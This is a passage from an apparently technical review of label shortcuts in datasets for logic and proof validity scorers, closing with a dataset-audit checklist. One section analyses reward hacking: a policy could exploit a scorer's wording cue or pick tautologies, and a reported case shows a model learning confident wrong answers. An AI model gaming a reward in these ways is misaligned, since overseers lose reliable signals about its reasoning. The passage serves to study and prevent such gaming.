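| HANS | 69.2 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 86.0 |

ProcessBench scores rose by ten points, which a quirk of the symbolic training data is unlikely to explain because ProcessBench solutions are in ordinary prose, so something general must have carried over. The 12-point gain on HANS, an NLI test designed to catch models that rely on word overlap, also suggests this. The gains on the two logic datasets are less convincing. On average they were not statistically significant for either model, and accuracy on FOLIO fell slightly for Qwen.

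Some of the improvement on ProcessBench may come from something other than learning logic, however. The untrained models had only instructions to go by, so training may have partly taught the scorers how to use the labels "correct" and "incorrect". The scorers could also have learned that errors tend to occur in later or longer steps, a pattern that would carry over to mathematics. A useful control would compare a scorer trained on the full data with one trained without the premises and one trained on the step alone. If the last two also improved on ProcessBench, less of the gain would come from learning logic than it seems.

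More recently, *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to proofs in ordinary language. Language models wrote each proof step twice, once in prose and once for the proof assistant Lean. Lean checked the formal version, and the prose version received the same label. The project also labeled every step after the first failure as incorrect. The resulting dataset has 10,634 proofs.

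To limit shortcuts, the researchers removed incorrect proofs whose failing step states its own error, because a scorer could spot these without checking anything. They also designed the training reward so that giving every step the same label earns little on proofs with both correct and incorrect steps. Labeling every step correct still earns full marks on correct proofs, which make up 60% of the data.

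A four-billion-parameter model trained this way labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out proofs, up from 48.2% before training. Half of those proofs have no errors, so a program that labeled every step "correct" would score 50%, about what the untrained model scored. The trained model also improved clearly on two outside tests of proof checking, but hardly at all on ProcessBench (from 74.3% to 74.9%).

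Noise in the labels can create a subtler shortcut. Lean sometimes rejects a formal step even though the prose is sound. Another language model examined 30 steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and judged 13 in each class to be correct and justified. A scorer trained on such labels could learn which kinds of prose tend to fail in Lean, and this would raise its score on a test set built by the same process. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compare their scorer with models trained on other data, but their main comparison doesn't include one trained without the theorem statements.

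### What training against the scorer would reward

Developers can also use the validity scorer's output as a reward to train a policy, a model that writes the arguments it scores. What follows is an inference from the log-odds split and the worked example. None of the studies above trained a policy against a validity scorer with a known conclusion-only cue.

If the premises are fixed and the policy chooses the conclusion, it can raise its reward through either term. It can raise the first just by changing the wording, but to raise the second it has to find a conclusion that the premises support, or at least seem to support. In the worked example, adding the wrapper changes the odds from 1 to 7 into 3 to 1, which multiplies them by 21 whatever the premises are. If the premises count against a conclusion by 2 to 1, the scorer gives it a 7% chance of being valid without the wrapper and a 60%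 chance with it.

A policy would probably learn this early, because it is easy and always works. The earlier scorer solves 60% of items and follows the wrapper on the rest. On ordinary data, it accepts 96% of valid conclusions and 12% of invalid ones, so 89% of what it accepts is valid. Once the policy wraps everything, it reasons no worse than before, but the scorer accepts all valid conclusions and 40% of invalid ones, so the share drops to 71%.

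More training could make this worse by pushing the policy toward the kinds of arguments that the scorer can't solve, since errors there aren't penalized. That would break the independence assumption behind the 71%, and in the extreme case the scorer would accept everything the policy wrote.

What the policy learns would depend on the cue. With data like JustLogic, it would learn stock phrases. If real-world truth predicted the label, it would learn to draw conclusions that people already believe, whether or not the premises support them. The cue that comes from logic would push it towards weak conclusions, and a tautology would be the safest choice.

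The same argument applies to each step when a policy writes whole solutions. The changes that fooled the models in Shihab and colleagues' tests did not alter the final answer, so a policy could use them to gain reward without solving more problems.

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports a related failure with a different reward. It describes a test of Intuitor, a method that rewards a model for being certain of its own answers. The reward rose steadily throughout training, but after 150 steps accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems collapsed because the model had learned to give wrong answers with confidence. This reward doesn't check the answers at all, so a scorer that really solves 60% of its items should resist this failure better, though how much better is unknown.

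Best-of-N selection puts much less optimization pressure on a scorer than training does, because the solutions are written without regard to their scores. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that their scorer picked better proofs as the number of candidates grew. This is a good sign for using the scorer in selection, but it doesn't show that the scorer would remain reliable if a policy were trained to maximize its scores.

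*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that learned step scorers in general can be gamed in ways that a programmed check can't. One alternative is to reward the policy directly with the prover's verdict, as *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) does for first-order logic. The policy writes its steps in a structured form that a prover can check, so it gets no reward for wording alone. The weak point is then the translation, since a policy could write formal steps that are valid but don't match its prose.

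Developers who do train against a learned scorer could watch for the problem with a conclusion-only classifier, the same tool that revealed it. Trained on the scorer's own data, the classifier estimates the first term for anything the policy writes. If that estimate keeps rising during training but the share of sampled arguments that a prover finds valid does not, the scorer is rewarding the policy for its wording.

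## Removing shortcuts from the data or from training

The most direct fix is to build the dataset so that the conclusion carries no information about the label. A generator can write several sets of premises for each conclusion and use a prover to determine which sets entail it. The four arguments below combine two rules, two facts and two conclusions about Luna.

| Rule | Fact | Conclusion | Label |
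|---|---|---|---|
| All cats are animals. | Luna is a cat. | Luna is an animal. | valid |
| All animals are cats. | Luna is a cat. | Luna is an animal. | invalid |
| All cats are animals. | Luna is an animal. | Luna is a cat. | invalid |
| All animals are cats. | Luna is an animal. | Luna is a cat. | valid |

Each conclusion, rule and fact appears in one valid and one invalid argument, so none of them alone predicts the label. This includes the false rule, so its falsity doesn't predict the label. Word counts don't either, because all four arguments contain the same words.

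### Why pairing brings the conclusion-only test to its baseline

Suppose a dataset has k labels, and every conclusion c occurs with premises that give it each label equally often. Then P(y | c) = 1/k for every label y. Averaging over the conclusions gives P(y) = 1/k as well, so P(y | c) = P(y). The best possible conclusion-only accuracy is

Σ_c P(c) · max_y P(y | c) = Σ_c P(c) · 1/k = 1/k

which is the majority baseline. The result also covers every property of the conclusion, such as its length, its real-world truth or the presence of "not". The labels don't have to be equally frequent. If every conclusion were valid in 40% of its occurrences, knowing the conclusion would still not help.

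Using each conclusion in one valid and one invalid argument prevents the conclusion alone from predicting the label, but only if the labels are correct. If an edit meant to break an argument leaves it valid, the conclusion appears in two valid arguments and no invalid ones. Checking the edited arguments with a theorem prover catches this error. Tautologies must be excluded as conclusions because they follow from any premises, so a scorer trained only on paired data never sees one.

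Pairing doesn't remove cues that involve the premises and the conclusion together. If the program makes arguments invalid by replacing a needed premise with one about something else, invalid conclusions will share fewer words with their premises. A scorer could then do well by counting shared words, even though a conclusion-only classifier would stay at chance. Deleting the premise instead would make invalid arguments shorter. Reversing a rule, as in the table, avoids both problems but leaves another pattern, because the argument is valid exactly when the conclusion's category comes last in the rule. Checking for that pattern is almost the same as checking validity in an argument this short, but it would be a shortcut in a longer one, where the rule might depend on a fact that the premises don't establish.

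### Preference pairs with the same conclusion

Developers can also train a scorer on preference pairs, each consisting of a better and a worse argument. The usual loss for a pair with the same conclusion C and different premises is

−log σ(s(P₁, C) − s(P₂, C))

where s is the score, P₁ are the premises that entail C, P₂ are those that don't, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Write the score as u(C) + v(P, C), with u for the part that depends only on the conclusion, as in the log-odds split. The difference is then

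[u(C) + v(P₁, C)] − [u(C) + v(P₂, C)] = v(P₁, C) − v(P₂, C)

The conclusion-only term cancels, so changing it doesn't change the loss. Training therefore doesn't push the scorer to learn a cue from the conclusion, or to drop one it already has, for instance from pretraining or from earlier training on unbalanced data.

Suppose v is 3 for the valid argument and −3 for the invalid one. With u = 0 the scores are 3 and −3, and with u = 4 they are 7 and 1. The pair loss is 0.0025 in both cases. But if σ(s) is read as the probability of validity, the scorer with u = 4 gives the invalid argument a 73% chance of being valid. Ordinary cross-entropy, which is computed for each argument separately, penalizes this error. Its total for the two arguments is 0.10 when u = 0 and 1.31 when u = 4, and it is lowest at u = 0. Adding this loss on the same balanced pairs would therefore push the unwanted term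 u towards zero.

A neural network doesn't compute u and v separately, so pairwise training may still change u by accident. This matters when the scorer has to choose between different conclusions, because u no longer cancels. It also doesn't cancel in training pairs that have the same premises but different conclusions. If the better conclusions in such pairs tend to have a particular wording, the loss rewards the scorer for learning to prefer that wording.

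### Balancing labels for each set of premises

RobustLR (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) tests deductive reasoning with conclusions whose labels change as the premises change. For example, the rule "if p then q" and the fact p make the conclusion q true. Changing the rule to "if p and t then q" makes q unknown, and adding the fact t makes it true again. If the rule ends in "not q" instead, the same facts make q false.

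These families test whether a model responds to small logical changes, but their answers aren't balanced. In the family built around "and", q is unknown in four of the seven versions, true in two and false in one, so always answering "unknown" would be right 57% of the time. RoBERTa-Large had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1.00 on new problems like its training data, but 0.47 on the edited ones. T5-11B, a much larger model, scored 0.61, and people scored 0.88.

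Sanyal and colleagues balanced the labels within each set of premises in RobustLR's training data. Like the design of *LogicSkills*, this does little to stop a model from predicting labels from the conclusion alone, so negation in the conclusion could still be a cue to the label, as it is in ProofWriter. RobustLR's premises can also prove negative statements, which should weaken this cue, but the balancing doesn't rule it out.

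The researchers also trained RoBERTa without the "unknown" items, using equal numbers of true and false conclusions for each set of premises. It scored 0.83 on the edited problems and 0.86 on logically equivalent rewrites, still about 15% below its score on familiar problems. They argue that no statistical cue was left to learn, so cues can't explain the whole gap. The claim that no cue was left is too strong, because they didn't balance the conclusions themselves or the overlap between conclusions and premises. They may still be right about the gap, because the edits add conditions and negations to familiar problems, and a model could fail on those without relying on any cue.

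### New passages for old exam questions

A prover can't label the exam questions in ReClor and LogiQA because they are written in unrestricted prose. *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension* (Wang, Jian and Yang, 2024) uses GPT models instead. One model lists the premises in a passage and identifies whether they support, contradict or are irrelevant to each answer option. GPT-4 then replaces the premises behind the right answer with new ones that support a wrong option, and writes a new passage around them. Another version of GPT-4 answers the new question, and the researchers discard the question if the answer isn't the intended one.

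This produced 5,075 new questions from ReClor's 4,638 training questions, and 13,477 from LogiQA 2.0's 12,567. Each question would need three new passages for every option to be correct once, so both sets have a little over a third of the number needed. The new passages considerably weaken the cue in the options but don't remove it. In the combined ReClor data, a model that always chose the originally correct option would be right 48% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

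The gaps also follow a pattern. Wang and colleagues explain that some options can't be made correct because they use absolute words such as "must", and others because they violate common sense. These same features could help a model reject an option without reading the passage, so the method does least for the options that are easiest to reject.

The table shows percent accuracy on ReClor's test questions for two models trained with and without the new passages. The easy questions are those that models could already answer from the options alone. The comparison leaves out a second technique, which also trains the models to compare their reasoning on the old and new questions.

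| Model | Easy, without | Easy, with | Hard, without | Hard, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 59.2 | 63.5 | 46.7 | 51.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 73.1 | 74.1 | 60.6 | 65.5 |

Nearly all of LLaMA3's gain is on the hard questions, as expected if the model had learned to rely less on the options. LLaMA2 gained about as much on easy questions as on hard ones. But the gains may come from the extra data, since the new passages more than doubled the training set and no control used the same number of ordinary questions. The labels are also uncertain because a model checked them, and even GPT-4o, a later model, scored 89.3% on ReClor and only 74.8% on LogiQA 2.0.

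### Near-identical problems with opposite labels

Vompa and Tammet tried a similar repair on SimpleLogic, where a program can compute every label. They took training problems from RP, the method that draws facts and rules at random, and for each one generated a second problem with nearly the same surface statistics and the opposite label.

To make an unprovable conclusion provable, their program adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion. Making a provable conclusion unprovable is harder, because random problems often contain several proofs. The program removes facts or rules one at a time until no proof is left, and usually adds a harmless replacement for each. The conclusion nearly always stays the same, but for LP, the method that starts from the labels, the program had to switch to another conclusion in about a fifth of the provable problems.

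The table gives the correlation between the label and four features, before and after adding the new problems. Zero means no linear relationship.

| Feature | LP before | LP after | RP before | RP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.416 | 0.004 | 0.277 | 0.019 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | 0.437 | 0.003 | −0.139 | −0.100 |
| Number of rules ending in the queried adjective | 0.090 | −0.022 | 0.486 | 0.131 |
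| Branching factor | 0.102 | −0.003 | 0.082 | −0.021 |

The strongest cue left in RP is a joint one, the number of rules that lead to the queried adjective.

In LP, the near-zero correlation between the number of rules and the label comes from combining a correlation of 0.416 among the original problems with one of −0.410 among the new ones. A model that could tell the two groups apart could still use the rule count to predict the label, in opposite directions for each group. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge this possibility.

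They also found a cue in how earlier work had balanced proof depth. For unprovable problems, Zhang and colleagues had measured depth by how far a search backwards from the conclusion must go. In random problems, balancing by this measure leaves unprovable conclusions with a much lower forward depth (the number of rounds needed to derive everything derivable) than provable ones. Balancing by forward depth removes that difference.

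To measure the effect of the new problems, the researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on RP and tested it on LP. When they added the new problems, they halved the number of original ones to keep the amount of training data constant. Accuracy on LP rose from 76.9% to 85.1% for problems up to depth 6, and from 54.5% to 61.9% for depths 7 to 12. Accuracy on RP up to depth 6 barely changed (97.5% to 97.8%). Removing a shortcut should produce this pattern, since the shortcut still works on RP.

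These are averages over three runs. The first gain is 8.2 points with a spread of 6.4, and the second is 7.4 points with a spread of 2.7. If each spread is the standard deviation of the three differences, only the second gain is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The first has t = 2.2, below the threshold of 2.9.

The benefit also depended on how the model was trained. In those runs, it had learned both to write out proofs and to answer directly. When it learned only from final answers, adding the new problems lowered its accuracy on RP by 27.5 points on average, and the plainest version fell from 87.9% to 55.7%. The researchers suggest that without the shortcuts, such a model has nothing easy to start learning from. Training a validity scorer on balanced data may therefore also require labels for the individual steps.

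### Rewording or deleting existing items

Rewording the conclusions in an existing dataset is easy but does little to remove the shortcut. Nguyen (2023), in *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation*, added automatically altered conclusions to SNLI's training data, with random letters changed or words swapped for similar ones. The most effective method lowered conclusion-only accuracy from 69.37% to 68.23%. A synonym for a word that predicts the label usually predicts it too. The original items also stayed in the training data, so the classifier could still learn the old cues and apply them to the test set.

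Deleting items can remove a cue completely, but it may also discard much of the data. Suppose, as before, that 90 of 100 valid conclusions and 30 of 100 invalid ones have a stock phrase. To make the phrase uninformative by deletion alone, a designer can keep at most 30 items of each label with the phrase and 10 of each without it, which discards 60% of the data. Deleting every item that the phrase classifies correctly would reverse the cue, leaving 10 valid conclusions without the phrase and 30 invalid ones with it.

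In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) removed every SNLI item that contained a label-linked pattern, apparently whatever the item's label, and trained an NLI model called ESIM on the rest. A pattern is a sequence of up to three words, possibly with gaps, that occurs in at least 50 training conclusions, more than a share λ of which have the same label. For example, "Nobody" at the start of a conclusion goes with contradiction 99.7% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent. Test items are easy if every pattern in them points to the correct label, and hard if every pattern points to a wrong one.

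| λ | Training data kept | All items | Easy | Hard | Hard, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 48.9 |
| 0.6 | 19.8 | 78.6 | 79.4 | 63.6 | 62.2 |
| 0.7 | 43.8 | 83.8 | 88.2 | 68.8 | 64.2 |
| 0.8 | 67.4 | 86.2 | 92.1 | 70.9 | 67.9 |
| No deletion | 100 | 87.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 | – |

The last column is a good control because it separates the effect of losing data from the effect of losing patterns. At every threshold, deleting by pattern gave better results on the hard items than deleting at random. But the best gain over using all the data is only 2.7 points. The hard set seems to have just 327 items, so the sampling error is about 5 points, though two other models also improved slightly at the same threshold.

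The gap between easy and hard accuracy, which Liu and colleagues emphasize, is a misleading measure of success here. At λ = 0.5 the gap shrinks from 29 points to 9, mainly because accuracy on the easy items drops sharply, and accuracy on the hard items also falls. Removing every sentence that contains "nobody" also prevents a model from learning what the word means.

Adversarial filtering removes shortcuts without requiring anyone to define the shortcut patterns first. AFLite, a well-known version, represents each item as a fixed vector and repeatedly trains linear classifiers on random parts of the data. It scores each item by how often the classifiers trained without it label it correctly. It then deletes the highest-scoring items and repeats the process until few predictable ones remain.

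What AFLite deletes depends on what its input vectors represent. If they represent whole arguments, it may remove arguments that are predictable because they are simple, such as one-step proofs. If they represent only the conclusions, it would target conclusion-only cues. Either way, it tends to keep mislabeled items, because a wrong label is hard to predict. This matters less when a prover assigns the labels than when crowd workers do. But if a program can generate new items, few need to be deleted, because the program can add the ones the dataset lacks.

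### Training around a known cue

The remaining repairs leave the data alone and change the training. In a product of experts, the developer first trains a conclusion-only model b and freezes it. The main model m then trains as part of a combination:

p(y | P, C) = m(y | P, C) · b(y | C) / Σ_y′ m(y′ | P, C) · b(y′ | C)

The loss is computed on the combined prediction of m and b, but only m is kept after training. Suppose there are two labels and m gives each a probability of 0.5. If b gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the combined loss is 0.11, and m can reduce it only slightly. If b gives the correct label 0.1, the loss is 2.30, so m learns most from items where the cue points to the wrong label.

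If b is exactly p(y | C), then b supplies the first term of the log-odds split, and the loss is lowest when m supplies the second. In the earlier example, a bare conclusion had odds of 1 to 7 of being valid, and its premises favored validity by 3 to 1. An ordinary scorer gives this argument a 30% chance of being valid, while m alone gives it 75%. The ordinary scorer is better calibrated on data from the same program, but m is better calibrated once the stock phrase stops predicting validity.

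The method removes only what b has learned. The main model can still learn cues in the premises and in the relation between premises and conclusion.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) tests product-of-experts training, a method based on work by Christopher Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), on SNLI. Accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10%, a difference of about 20 of the 9,824 test items. This is well within the sampling error of 0.6 points for either figure, so the method had no detectable effect on ordinary accuracy. Agreement with the conclusion-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

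The method that Mathew describes isn't actually a product of experts. It multiplies each item's loss by

w = 1 / (confidence^1.5 + ε)

where confidence is the highest probability that the conclusion-only model gives to any label, and ε is a small constant. This lowers the weight of items with a strong cue even when the cue is wrong, and those are the items from which a true product of experts learns most. The reported weights don't fit the formula either. With three labels, confidence is at least 1/3, so no weight can be more than 5.2 times another. The paper reports weights of 0.27 and 2.74, a factor of ten.

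The bias model was also weak. The paper gives its accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.80% in the results table. Only the lower figure is consistent with the reported agreement of 45.00%, because two models that are right on 57.7% and 89.1% of items must both be right on at least 46.8%. Nguyen reached 69.37% with the same kind of language model, ELECTRA-small, on the same dataset. Mathew's bias model therefore achieved only about a third of Nguyen's gain over the majority baseline, and the training could not protect the main model against the shortcuts that the bias model missed. Mathew's study of the exponent is a simulation, so it gives no evidence that 1.5 is the best choice.

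Adversarial debiasing uses a conclusion-only classifier in a different way. The main model turns the conclusion into a vector, and a second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the label from that vector alone. The adversary trains to lower its own loss. The part of the main model that produces the vector trains to lower

L_label − α · L_adversary

where L_label is the loss on the real task and α sets how strongly the model should frustrate the adversary. Liu and colleagues apply the method to models that represent each sentence as a separate vector, and report that guidance from their patterns helps.

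The cue is hard to remove because the words that give the label away also carry meaning. The vector for "Nobody is sleeping" has to record the negation, or the model can't compare the sentence with its premises. But if negated conclusions are mostly contradictions in the data, the adversary can use the negation to predict the label. A large α may destroy information that the task requires, and a small one may leave the cue in place. The method also suits validity scorers less well than older NLI models, because current language models read the premises and the conclusion together and never produce a separate vector for the conclusion.

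### Can balancing ever be complete?

Gardner and colleagues (2021) describe many language tasks as competency problems, in which no word on its own should be informative about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that trying to meet this standard by balancing data will fail, because models will learn ever smaller correlations.

Even if every individual word is balanced across labels, pairs of words can still determine the label, as in the code-word version of SNLI. If the pairs are balanced too, triples can still determine it. Thirty yes/no features have 60 values to balance one at a time, 1,740 combinations of values in pairs and 32,480 in triples. Balancing combinations of every size would require each complete item to occur equally often with each label, which would leave nothing to learn.

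Schwartz and Stanovsky add that full balancing would remove common sense and world knowledge along with the cues. This objection is weaker for validity scorers, which are supposed to ignore real-world truth.

The main argument is correct, but as with SimpleLogic, it doesn't show that whatever remains is a shortcut. In the four arguments about Luna, what remains is how the rule connects the fact to the conclusion, which a scorer should learn.

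Designers also have more control over generated data than Gardner and colleagues, or Schwartz and Stanovsky, could assume for text written by people. Discarding surplus problems takes a great deal of computation when several features have to balance at once, as the work on SimpleLogic showed. With a generator and a prover, the designer can instead change one feature, recompute the label and add whichever combination is missing. The number of premises is still awkward to balance this way, because monotonicity creates a natural trend that the designer has to work against. But removing the easiest cues can be worthwhile even when others remain, since Vompa and Tammet's gains on LP came from balancing that was visibly incomplete.

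### Checking a dataset with a prover's labels

The following checks assume two labels, valid and invalid, and a formula for every sentence. They start with the cheapest.

1. **Verify the labels.** Run a second prover on every argument. Require a proof for "valid" and a counterexample for "invalid", so that an argument on which the prover ran out of time doesn't count as invalid. Remove arguments with inconsistent premises, because everything follows from those.

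2. **Count labels for each conclusion.** Do this once for the exact wording and once for the formula. List every conclusion that occurs with only one label, and add an argument with the other label or remove the conclusion. Tautologies and contradictions will appear on this list.

3. **Keep related items together.** Put all arguments with the same conclusion, and all edited copies of the same argument, in the same part of the data. If one member of a pair is in the training part and the other in the test part, a classifier that memorizes the first label will get the second one wrong, and its score will drop below chance for no interesting reason.

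4. **Run the conclusion-only test.** Train a word-count classifier and a fine-tuned language model by cross-validation. In perfectly paired data, both must score exactly 50%, because they give the same answer to both members of each pair. Any other score means that the pairing has failed somewhere, perhaps because the verbalization step worded the two copies of a conclusion differently. If the dataset isn't paired, compare the score with the majority baseline, allowing for sampling error.

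5. **Run the same test on the premises alone.** This catches differences in length, in the number of rules and in how plausible the premises are.

6. **Test simple joint features.** Give a small classifier the share of the conclusion's words that occur in the premises, the longest run of shared words, whether both contain a negation, and the number of rules that end in the conclusion's predicate. Use a classifier that can combine features, such as a set of decision trees, since a correlation of zero can hide two opposite ones. If the program edits existing arguments, also train a classifier to distinguish originals from edited copies. If it succeeds, check each group for cues separately.

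7. **Train the scorer three times.** Use the full arguments, the arguments without premises, and the arguments with each conclusion's premises in scrambled word order. The third version keeps the overlap and destroys most of the logic. If it comes close to the first, the full scorer may be doing little more than matching words.

8. **Test on data from a different generator.** Choose one that produces the same kinds of argument with different statistics, as LP does for RP, and include a set in which the strongest cue from steps 4 to 6 points to the wrong label. Report accuracy separately for short and long proofs, because BERT's reliance on the number of rules hardly showed on the short ones.

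9. **Look for a leftover preference between conclusions.** For each conclusion, average the scorer's output over equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments. Then check whether the averages vary with length, negation, stock phrases or real-world truth. This step is essential for a scorer trained on pairs that share a conclusion, because its training loss can't reveal such a preference.
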